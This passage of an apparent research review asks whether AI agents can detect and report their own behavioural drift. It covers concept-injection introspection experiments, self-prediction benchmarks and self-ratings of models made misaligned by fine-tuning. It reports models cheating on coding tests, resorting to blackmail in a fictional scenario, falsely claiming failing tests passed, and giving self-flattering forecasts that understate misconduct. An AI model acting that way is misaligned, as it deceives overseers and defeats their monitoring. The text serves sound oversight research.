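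*h′* = *h* + α*v*

α sets the strength of the injection. Models often fail to detect a weak injection, while a very strong one dominates the answer. One model with a strong "vegetables" injection replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a hit only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injection before the concept word appears. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own text. In one such case, the model wrote that it detected nothing, used the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, then remarked that this was odd and changed its answer.

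Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had hits in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one, though some variants trained to avoid refusals often reported one. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean roughly 3,000 false alarms in the 99,900 normal sessions of the earlier example.

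Lindsey also tested whether a model can recognise an output as its own intention. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Adding the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the earlier sentence made it more likely to claim the word as intended, but adding the pattern after the forced reply did not. So the model's answer depended on some trace of what it had been about to say, and not only on the text.

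An agent with this ability might deny having written words that someone else had inserted into its history. But the experiment also led the model to claim a word it had never chosen and invent a reason for choosing it. The ability also seems limited. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites two studies in which researchers altered models' written reasoning and then asked the models whether anyone had altered it. The models detected the changes at modest rates.

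The intention test worked best at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, and the injected-thought test worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that several narrow mechanisms are involved. If that is right, a model that passes one test of self-report may still fail another.

### Noticing that something is odd

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injected-thought test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models reported an injection far more often than they named the injected concept correctly. Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and about 75% of those guesses were "apple". The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

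Lederman and Mahowald ran further experiments to separate detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. When they inserted the concept word into the model's earlier output, identification improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but injections in the later layers led to far fewer mentions of the concept. Wrong guesses appeared around 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took up to about 43 words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models really do detect something unusual, then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

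*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) traces how Google's Gemma3-27B detects disturbances to its internal state. Components called gates push the model towards answering "No" by default. A very large number of other components each respond weakly to some kind of disturbance, and together they switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

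Models seem to acquire this circuit late in training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, detection became reliable only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose about sixfold, but there were also some false alarms.

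| Model | Study | Reports an injection | Also names it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layers | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B, weaker injection | Macar and colleagues | 11% | 5% | 0% |
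| The same, refusal direction removed | Macar and colleagues | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different strengths and Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their detection rates.

A model's report that something is off could still be useful even if it doesn't identify the problem, because it gives a supervisor enough reason to look. When a model makes a more specific claim, such as "I am cutting corners", these experiments suggest that it is guessing the specifics.

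### Rival explanations

An injection might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this explained the whole effect in the small Llama-3.1-8B, because injection increased "yes" answers just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found little of it in the larger models they tested.

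In their closer controls, however, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself at many layers. Even at one of the settings where it did distinguish the two, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so it does detect some of them, but a single "yes" isn't enough to tell whether it has detected one.

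A model might also infer from its own strange output that a concept had been injected. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) ruled this out by fixing the wording of the opening exchange in advance, injecting a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed that exchange, and then asking about the injection. Without any explanation of introspection, the injection barely changed the probability of a "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document on how introspection in language models could work, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. A few layers before the output, the probability of "yes" approached 100%, but the final layers suppressed it. A model may therefore deny a state that is detectable in its inner layers, so a journal that reports no problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

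Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always identified "programming" correctly but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising the injection. The controls also leave room for doubt, because injection shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions by more than it shifted the introspective answer.

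Researchers also disagree about whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that the results are consistent with ordinary anomaly detection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises their reason, which is that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) answers that detecting an internal change is introspection if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't come from the model reading its own text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

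For early warning, confusing strange input with a change inside the model matters more than the choice of label. Agents constantly read odd web pages, broken files and strange error messages. If these trigger the same signal as an internal change, the false-alarm rate could be far higher in real work than in controlled laboratory prompts.

There is little evidence on whether models can observe states that researchers did not plant. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components that detect anomalies also help models report signals of their own. This suggests that the components found in the injection experiments have a wider use, although the study leaves open whether models have privileged access to their own states without fine-tuning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes a test that compared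 models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

### States that change behaviour while the text stays calm

An internal state can push an agent towards misconduct without showing in the tone of its writing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then extracted an activation pattern for each emotion. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, the "desperate" pattern rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the model's shortcut passed the tests.

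Artificially adding the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, while adding the "calm" pattern reduced it. The same was true of blackmail in a fictional office scenario, where an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Reducing "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. A monitor looking for signs of distress would have missed those cases, though one looking for the cheating itself might have caught them.

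*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the timing. The researchers extracted a "task badness" pattern from 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and avoided emotional words. The researchers then tracked the pattern in Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks with contradictory tests, comparing 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the cheat, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations, compared with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the runs without cheating. The two groups separated about five turns before the cheat.

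The rise gives substantial lead time, but it is only a modest signal. It distinguished cheating runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed level would work as an alarm, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

Subtracting the pattern cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, and adding it on another raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These artificial changes to the pattern were about ten times as large as its natural rise, so the state probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. A stronger subtraction ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, so its progress reports would have been falsely reassuring.

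In one excerpt from the task with 97% cheating, unsteered Qwen reasoned calmly that the test must contain a typo. When the researchers added task badness, it wrote more about frustration and going in circles. After 23 failures on a difficult problem, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it might cheat and named the forbidden function it was thinking of using, which would have been a good warning. Its level of task badness would have been a poor one, because it was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

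It is uncertain what such a pattern represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that patterns extracted from stories may represent the situations in which an emotion arises instead of the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averaging the vectors of the words in such stories can also tell the emotions apart, though that does not explain why adding the patterns changes behaviour. If "desperate" means only that the tests keep failing, an honest report of it would add little, because a supervisor can already see the failures in the log.

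These experiments measured the state and the behaviour, but did not test whether a model could report the state when asked. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also built a pattern from a model's ratings of itself, and it was almost unrelated to task badness. This is discouraging, but the two methods differ enough that it may mean little.

### What an unprompted journal entry is worth

Most of the successes above came after a prompt that explained injection and asked about it. An agent writing a journal wouldn't normally get such a prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested real introspection. Macar and colleagues also found that two open models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt left out the explanation.

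If journal entries about feeling "off" were as informative as those answers, they would appear in 42 of the 100 drifting sessions and 19,980 of the normal ones in the earlier example of 100,000 sessions. About 0.2% of these entries would come from drifting sessions, compared with 0.1% of sessions picked at random. An entry that mentions particular shortcuts is more useful, but mainly because someone can check it against the log, whether the agent introspected or just reread its own work.

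A fixed question in the journal template would probably work better than waiting for an agent to volunteer something. The question would need testing on normal sessions of each model, because wording that improves one model's accuracy can reduce another's. One document raised accuracy from 50% to 70% in Pearson-Vogel's main model but lowered it from 75% to 38% in Llama-3.3-70B.

These experiments do not establish how well an agent could report real drift. The injection studies mostly planted single nouns, at strengths chosen because they worked, and Lindsey leaves open whether models can observe their own preferences or behavioural tendencies. Opus 4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at this. But drift could be harder to notice than an injected noun, because the circuit in Gemma responds to activity that does not fit the context, and drift can come with a context that makes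 it fit. If an agent's notes already recommend quick fixes, or its last twenty attempts have failed, a leaning towards shortcuts may not register as an anomaly.

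## Tests that compare what models say they would do with what they do

A supervisor can check whether a model's answers about itself are accurate, without knowing how the model produces them, by asking how often it would do something and then counting how often it does. This is a test of self-prediction, a model's forecast of its own behaviour. Accurate forecasts would help to catch drift, because a supervisor could ask for new ones every week.

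Blandfort and Pawar ran a much larger test of this kind than earlier researchers had. Their nine evaluations cover sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure, demographic bias, exam accuracy and several kinds of agent behaviour. They tested twelve model configurations: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three each with and without reasoning. They compared fifteen ways of predicting behaviour, some of which do not involve querying the model.

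### Scoring a forecast

Each evaluation measures a rate for each of its conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers a multiple-choice question, a simulated user insists that another option is right, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The score is the correlation (*r*) between the predicted and measured rates across conditions, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

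The correlation measures whether a model's forecasts are higher where it is more likely to misbehave, but not whether their overall level is right. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in physics, 30% in law and 50% in ethics. Forecasts of 2%, 6% and 10% would score a perfect 1, although they are far too low. A forecast of 30% for every subject would score 0, although it matches the average.

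When Blandfort and Pawar described the situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would give in, it answered 0% for every subject. It gave in more often in some subjects than in others, but identical forecasts can't rank the subjects, so they count as zero. Once Llama had seen the exact questions, its forecasts scored +0.20. A forecast based only on the other models' average rate of giving in scored +0.37.

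The measured rates come from small samples, such as 20 questions per subject, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, for every combination of model and evaluation. They dropped combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise accounts for more than half the variation between conditions.

The researchers chose their prompts using one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining conditions (the frozen test split) once. Of thirteen expectations, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

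### Taking the self out of the question

A model could predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants tend to behave. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". A model with knowledge of itself should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself.

| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
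|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 when a different model read the same record |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.35 for the average of other models' answers about themselves |
| Only other models' measured behaviour | Not asked | +0.53 |

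The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the generic question did as well as the personal one. The +0.35 comes from averaging several forecasts, which has an advantage over a single forecast because individual errors cancel out. A fairer comparison is between how well each model's answers fitted its own behaviour (+0.27) and how well they fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25).

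A model reading a scenario addressed to "you" might imagine itself in it even when the final question is about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and varied only the subject of the final question. On the conditions they used for tuning, the personal question scored +0.07 and the generic one +0.06.

A model can show self-knowledge only where it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation is specific to a model as

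specific share = 1 − (*r*ₚ / *c*)²,

where *r*ₚ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r*ₚ is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 56%. For exam accuracy it was only about 4%, since models find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little.

The demographic bias evaluation, which covers decisions such as loans and parole, is a better test because about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model and the model saw everything that defined each case. The personal and generic questions both scored +0.26. The personal answers contained a little more information than other models' behaviour could account for, but a careful reading of the items might also explain that.

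Larger models did not forecast detectably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher than smaller models' (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). That interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to set a tighter limit on any gain, so this was one of the three expectations that failed.

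### Answers that flatter the model

Models gave different forecasts about themselves than about AI agents in general, mostly in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts about themselves were 15 percentage points lower when based on a description and 9 points lower when based on the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the shift went the other way. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they fixed in advance.

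The 15 points measure the distance from the generic answer, not from the truth. When models forecast reward hacking from a description, their answers were on average only 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. Across all the evaluations, asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7 but raised the typical error from 25 to 27. The generic question is less likely to give false reassurance, but it doesn't produce an accurate rate.

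The denials grew stronger as the questions became more explicit. Given a loose description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would reward-hack in 75% of cases. When told that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, it forecast 0%. In another evaluation, which includes blackmail and leaving a person to die, models forecast rates close to 0% even when shown the whole scenario, but the measured rates in the lethal scenario reached 85%.

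Part of the explanation may be that models take "would you" as a question about what they ought to do. When models forecast their own behaviour from a description, 72% of the forecasts were exactly zero, compared with 49% of forecasts about AI agents in general.

The models may also have known how they would behave and hidden it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from opinion surveys, in which the model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives a predicted rate for that behaviour without the model having to admit to it. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Rewriting the question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced informative admissions from one model on one evaluation. In general, the more strongly the wording encouraged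 admissions, the less the answers tracked behaviour. So there is little sign that the models knew their denials were false, although these tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

### Long tasks and well-behaved models

The results are weaker evidence about agents than about models answering single questions. In the four agentic evaluations, even a model given the exact items saw only the opening of the task. In one, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent for up to 40 steps while a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. The model has to predict its behaviour over the whole conversation from the opening, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of that prediction rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

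Self-knowledge could have helped most in predicting policy violations, because about 97% of the variation in them was specific to the individual model. The other models' average behaviour was useless as a predictor (−0.09). Self-prediction from the opening scored +0.11, but unfortunately this was tested on only seven conditions, too few to conclude much.

Blandfort and Pawar had to drop nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never misbehaved, and a correlation cannot be calculated without variation in behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each took no harmful action in 480 runs of the blackmail evaluation (24 conditions with 20 runs each), which is compatible with an average rate of at most about 0.6%. A forecast of 0% would have been right for these models, so the headline scores leave out the cases in which "I would not" was most accurate. The models may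 also have recognised that they were being tested, which the study could not check.

### Models trained to predict themselves

An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that two models each predicted their own responses better than the other model did. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own short responses, such as what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's responses. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

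Their second experiment is closer to drift. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded without explicitly teaching it about the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Early warning from self-prediction would require forecasts to change with behaviour in this way. But the accuracy is low, and predicting the second character of an answer is very different from predicting misconduct.

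Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, which would explain why its ability to predict itself fades as answers get longer. Their trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or how long their response would be. Models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when the question was whether they would change their answer under pushback. Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The results of the two studies therefore agree on sycophancy, the behaviour that both tested.

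*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection: a model may predict itself better than another model does only because the two differ in training or in what they learn easily. Training each model to predict the other shows that neither was simply the better predictor, but GPT-4o may still be badly suited to learning Llama's habits, and Llama to learning GPT-4o's. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the result shows privileged access but argue that a model can simulate its own processing without monitoring it. This distinction matters less to a supervisor, who could use an accurate simulation if it extended to the tasks agents do.

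In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on more varied behaviour. They looked for odd responses in real conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to forecast whether such edits would change their own behaviour or each other's. A model trained to forecast the other's behaviour did as well as one trained to forecast its own. Larger models might still be better at forecasting themselves, since both of these are small and Binder and colleagues also found almost no such advantage in the weaker GPT-3.5.

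The evidence from explanations is more positive. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations help others predict its behaviour, even for Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that the explanations could have drawn on. But those models explained a decision they had just made, and others predicted what they would do in a similar case. Forecasting how often a model will do something across many situations may be a different ability.

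Blandfort and Pawar tested that possibility by repeating Binder's training on four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on questions about its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its forecasts of rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that training can teach a model to report information about an answer that is already in the activations producing it, but that no single computation of this kind contains a tendency across hundreds of situations. They haven't looked inside the models to test this hypothesis.

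### Teaching a model its own record

A developer could measure how often a model behaves in certain ways and train it to state the results. Blandfort and Pawar also did this, using a large set of yes-or-no questions. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training made the models better at forecasting this gap, but it also changed the gap.

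This happens because the same weights produce both the forecasts and the behaviour. Training a model to write "83" when asked about its habits alters weights that it also uses when it acts. The label describes the model before training, so it no longer quite fits the trained model. Repeated rounds of measuring and retraining might bring the forecasts and behaviour together if each round changed the behaviour less than the last, but Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round. The measured gap changed by about 5 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and about 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. They describe Llama as partly reporting on the model it used to be.

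The training can also make self-knowledge appear to improve when it hasn't. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation for Llama's forecasts rose by 0.218. But the correlation for the other models' average also rose by 0.126, because the training had made Llama behave more like them. That leaves a gain of 0.092 that might be self-knowledge. Gains of this kind did not carry over consistently to other evaluations.

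Putting the record in the prompt improved forecasts without changing the weights. But when six models each read every model's record, they predicted no better from their own records (+0.24) than from the others' (+0.25). The useful information was in the record, and a supervisor who has it can give it to any competent model.

### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

Stated preferences look more reliable in some settings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five models choose between pairs of entities from a set of 72, which gave a preference ranking for each model. In separate sessions, the models advised a user on which of two entities to donate to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the preference rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about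 entities they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The preferences had much less influence on how well the models worked. When correct answers on a reading test would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better scored 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred. On agentic tasks, including hacking challenges, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they had too few runs to detect a small one.

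These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations for self-prediction, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question, and neither requires the model to admit anything. The study also has no counterpart to the generic-agent question. If most models prefer the same charities, another model's preferences might have predicted the advice just as well.

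Counting an agent's attempts at a task may reveal preferences that a supervisor would miss by checking only whether the task succeeded. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send Bitcoin to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error. The more a model said it liked a recipient, the more times it tended to try, though the link was small.

Other studies find a gap between what models say and what they do, and what they say is sometimes more flattering. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models expressed more concern for other people and the environment when asked about their preferences than they showed in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff. Consistent preferences don't necessarily affect behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings that predicted about 94% of seven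 models' further choices between outcomes, but reported a gap between those rankings and what the models did.

### When an agent says "I would not do that"

A denial is informative only if agents that will misbehave give it less often than agents that won't:

odds of misbehaviour after a denial = odds before × (share of misbehaving agents that deny it / share of safe agents that deny it).

In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of misuse under pressure, every model flatly denied that it would misbehave, but nine entries did, at an average rate of about 42%. If drifting and non-drifting agents always deny misbehaving, a denial doesn't change the odds that an agent is drifting. A supervisor who thought that one agent in a thousand was drifting should still think so after hearing the denial.

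If the behaviour can't be measured, Blandfort and Pawar recommend describing the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do in it. This is a sensible way to judge whether a new kind of task is risky. It can't show that a particular agent has started to drift, because an answer about AI agents in general shouldn't change when one of them does.

Running the agent on invented scenarios is not a dependable substitute either. Across the nine evaluations, the correlation between behaviour in such scenarios and behaviour in the real tests was only +0.14. It was much higher for blackmail and similar misconduct, at +0.56, but fell to +0.27 when the model writing the scenarios had seen the real ones. Those scenarios reproduced the format of the real ones, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

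Asking one agent the same question every week might still reveal drift if its answers changed with its behaviour, even if they were always too low. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this because they compared situations rather than changes over time. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that a model's answers can change with its behaviour after special training, and studies of models' self-ratings after harmful fine-tuning test this more directly.

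## Self-descriptions of models whose behaviour has been changed by training

Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it behaves differently, to test whether its descriptions of itself change too. They measure its behaviour and ask it to describe itself both before and after the fine-tuning.

Betley and colleagues began this line of work in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models about that behaviour. One model learned to choose gambles over guaranteed payoffs, another learned to write insecure code, and a third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which it has to get its partner to say a secret word without using the word itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three set-ups on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for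 Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

The questions were simple, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, or how secure its code was on a scale from 0 to 100. The gambling model described itself correctly every time, and the insecure-code model did so in 85% of its answers. In the game, the share of correct answers was 66% for one secret word and 56% for the other.

### One cause for the behaviour and the description

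These models may have produced their new self-descriptions without observing anything about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what fine-tuning adds to the activations of Gemma 3 12B. The addition pointed in almost the same direction whether the model was reading its training examples or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect injected a constant pattern, much as researchers do in concept injection. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words closest to this pattern included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a single pattern of this kind to the original model was enough to produce the new self-descriptions.

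Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model has a pattern for a concept such as caution and uses it for many purposes. Fine-tuning strengthens the pattern, so the model acts more cautiously and also calls itself cautious. In that case, the description is good evidence of the behaviour, even if the model never examined its own conduct. But if an agent drifts through some other change, its description may stay the same.

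Bozoukov and colleagues found that the patterns for risk-taking and insecure code were nearly unrelated, even in the same model. Adding the risk pattern led the model to describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of its answers. A model that reports one change in its behaviour may therefore fail to report another.

Training can make self-description worse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The share of dishes for which it left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked it to list the ingredients it would use, and then any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. In the second list, the original model named an average of 0.48 of the five, while the trained versions named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

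The trained model could still predict its own recipes fairly well. Its answers about what it would put in a dish matched its later recipes for 87.8% of the ingredients, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each one. But its descriptions of normal cooking had changed. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, and the trained versions did so for 36% or 14%.

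A drifted agent might likewise describe its current behaviour accurately without recognising that the behaviour is unusual. If so, a supervisor would do better to ask the agent what it would do next, and compare the answer with its earlier answers, than to ask whether it has changed.

### Making models harmful and then repairing them

In the experiments above, the training examples displayed the behaviour the researchers asked about. Drift is more likely to be a side effect of training for something else. Emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow flawed data, resembles drift more closely. A model trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions may go on to insult people or recommend intimidation. Its training data contains no such behaviour, so the model can't report the change by repeating the data.

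Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They trained one version of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then tried to repair each version by training it on correct answers or secure code. The three originals, six misaligned versions and six repaired ones made 15 variants.

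To measure harmfulness, they gave each variant 320 prompts designed to provoke stereotypes, insults or dangerous advice. They collected ten replies to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 score them and kept only the most harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 in the original models to 0.71 after training on the wrong trivia answers and 0.39 after training on the insecure code.

They also asked the models to describe themselves on six pairs of traits, such as harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest. They asked in four ways:

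- The model chose one of the two words.
- It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rated how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it.
- It answered an unrelated question after reading a rule that, for example, harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German.

Each variant answered 500 times per method for each pair of traits, and its self-rating is the average over the four methods. The models trained on wrong trivia described themselves as most misaligned when choosing between words and least misaligned when giving numbers, so a supervisor tracking an agent over time would need to keep the wording and format fixed.

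On the harmless-or-harmful pair, the average self-rating rose from 0.02 to 0.62 after training on the wrong trivia and to 0.36 after training on the insecure code. Across the 15 variants, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 means both measures rank the variants in the same order. The models also chose between harmless and harmful options in hypothetical situations, and these stated intentions matched measured harmfulness more closely, at 0.90.

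A model trained to give wrong trivia answers might call itself harmful because "harmless" would be the right answer. This may have inflated the trivia models' self-ratings, but it can't explain all of the results, since the models trained on insecure code had seen no wrong trivia answers and also rated themselves as more harmful.

### A false all-clear

The repair worked much better on the full model than on the smaller ones, and the smaller models' self-ratings did not reflect this. These are the results for the trivia versions:

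| Model | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness | Harmful stated intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Original | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Full | Misaligned | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Full | Repaired | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mini | Original | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mini | Misaligned | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Mini | Repaired | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Nano | Original | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
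| Nano | Misaligned | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Nano | Repaired | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The measured score counts the worst of ten replies, while the self-rating averages all the answers, so 0.60 and 0.17 are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is how much of the rise in each score the repair undid:

share undone = (misaligned − repaired) / (misaligned − original).

For nano, the repair undid about 20% of the rise in measured harmfulness, 81% of the rise in self-rated harmfulness and 96% of the rise in harmful intentions. For mini, the figures were about 15%, 56% and 76%. Anyone who relied on these models' answers to check the repair would have greatly overestimated its success.

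The self-ratings did not fully return to their original levels. The repaired nano's self-rating was 0.17, compared with 0.06 for the original, a difference that might have led a supervisor to investigate. But a supervisor who compared it only with the misaligned version would have seen a large improvement.

The ratings also did not show how much harm remained. The repaired nano from the coding experiment rated itself as more harmful than the repaired trivia nano did (0.31 against 0.17), but its measured harmfulness was much lower (0.23 against 0.60). Across the six repaired variants, the published averages give a rank correlation of only about 0.4 between self-rated and measured harmfulness. Six variants are too few for a firm conclusion, but self-ratings seem to separate badly misaligned models from normal ones better than they rank the cases in between.

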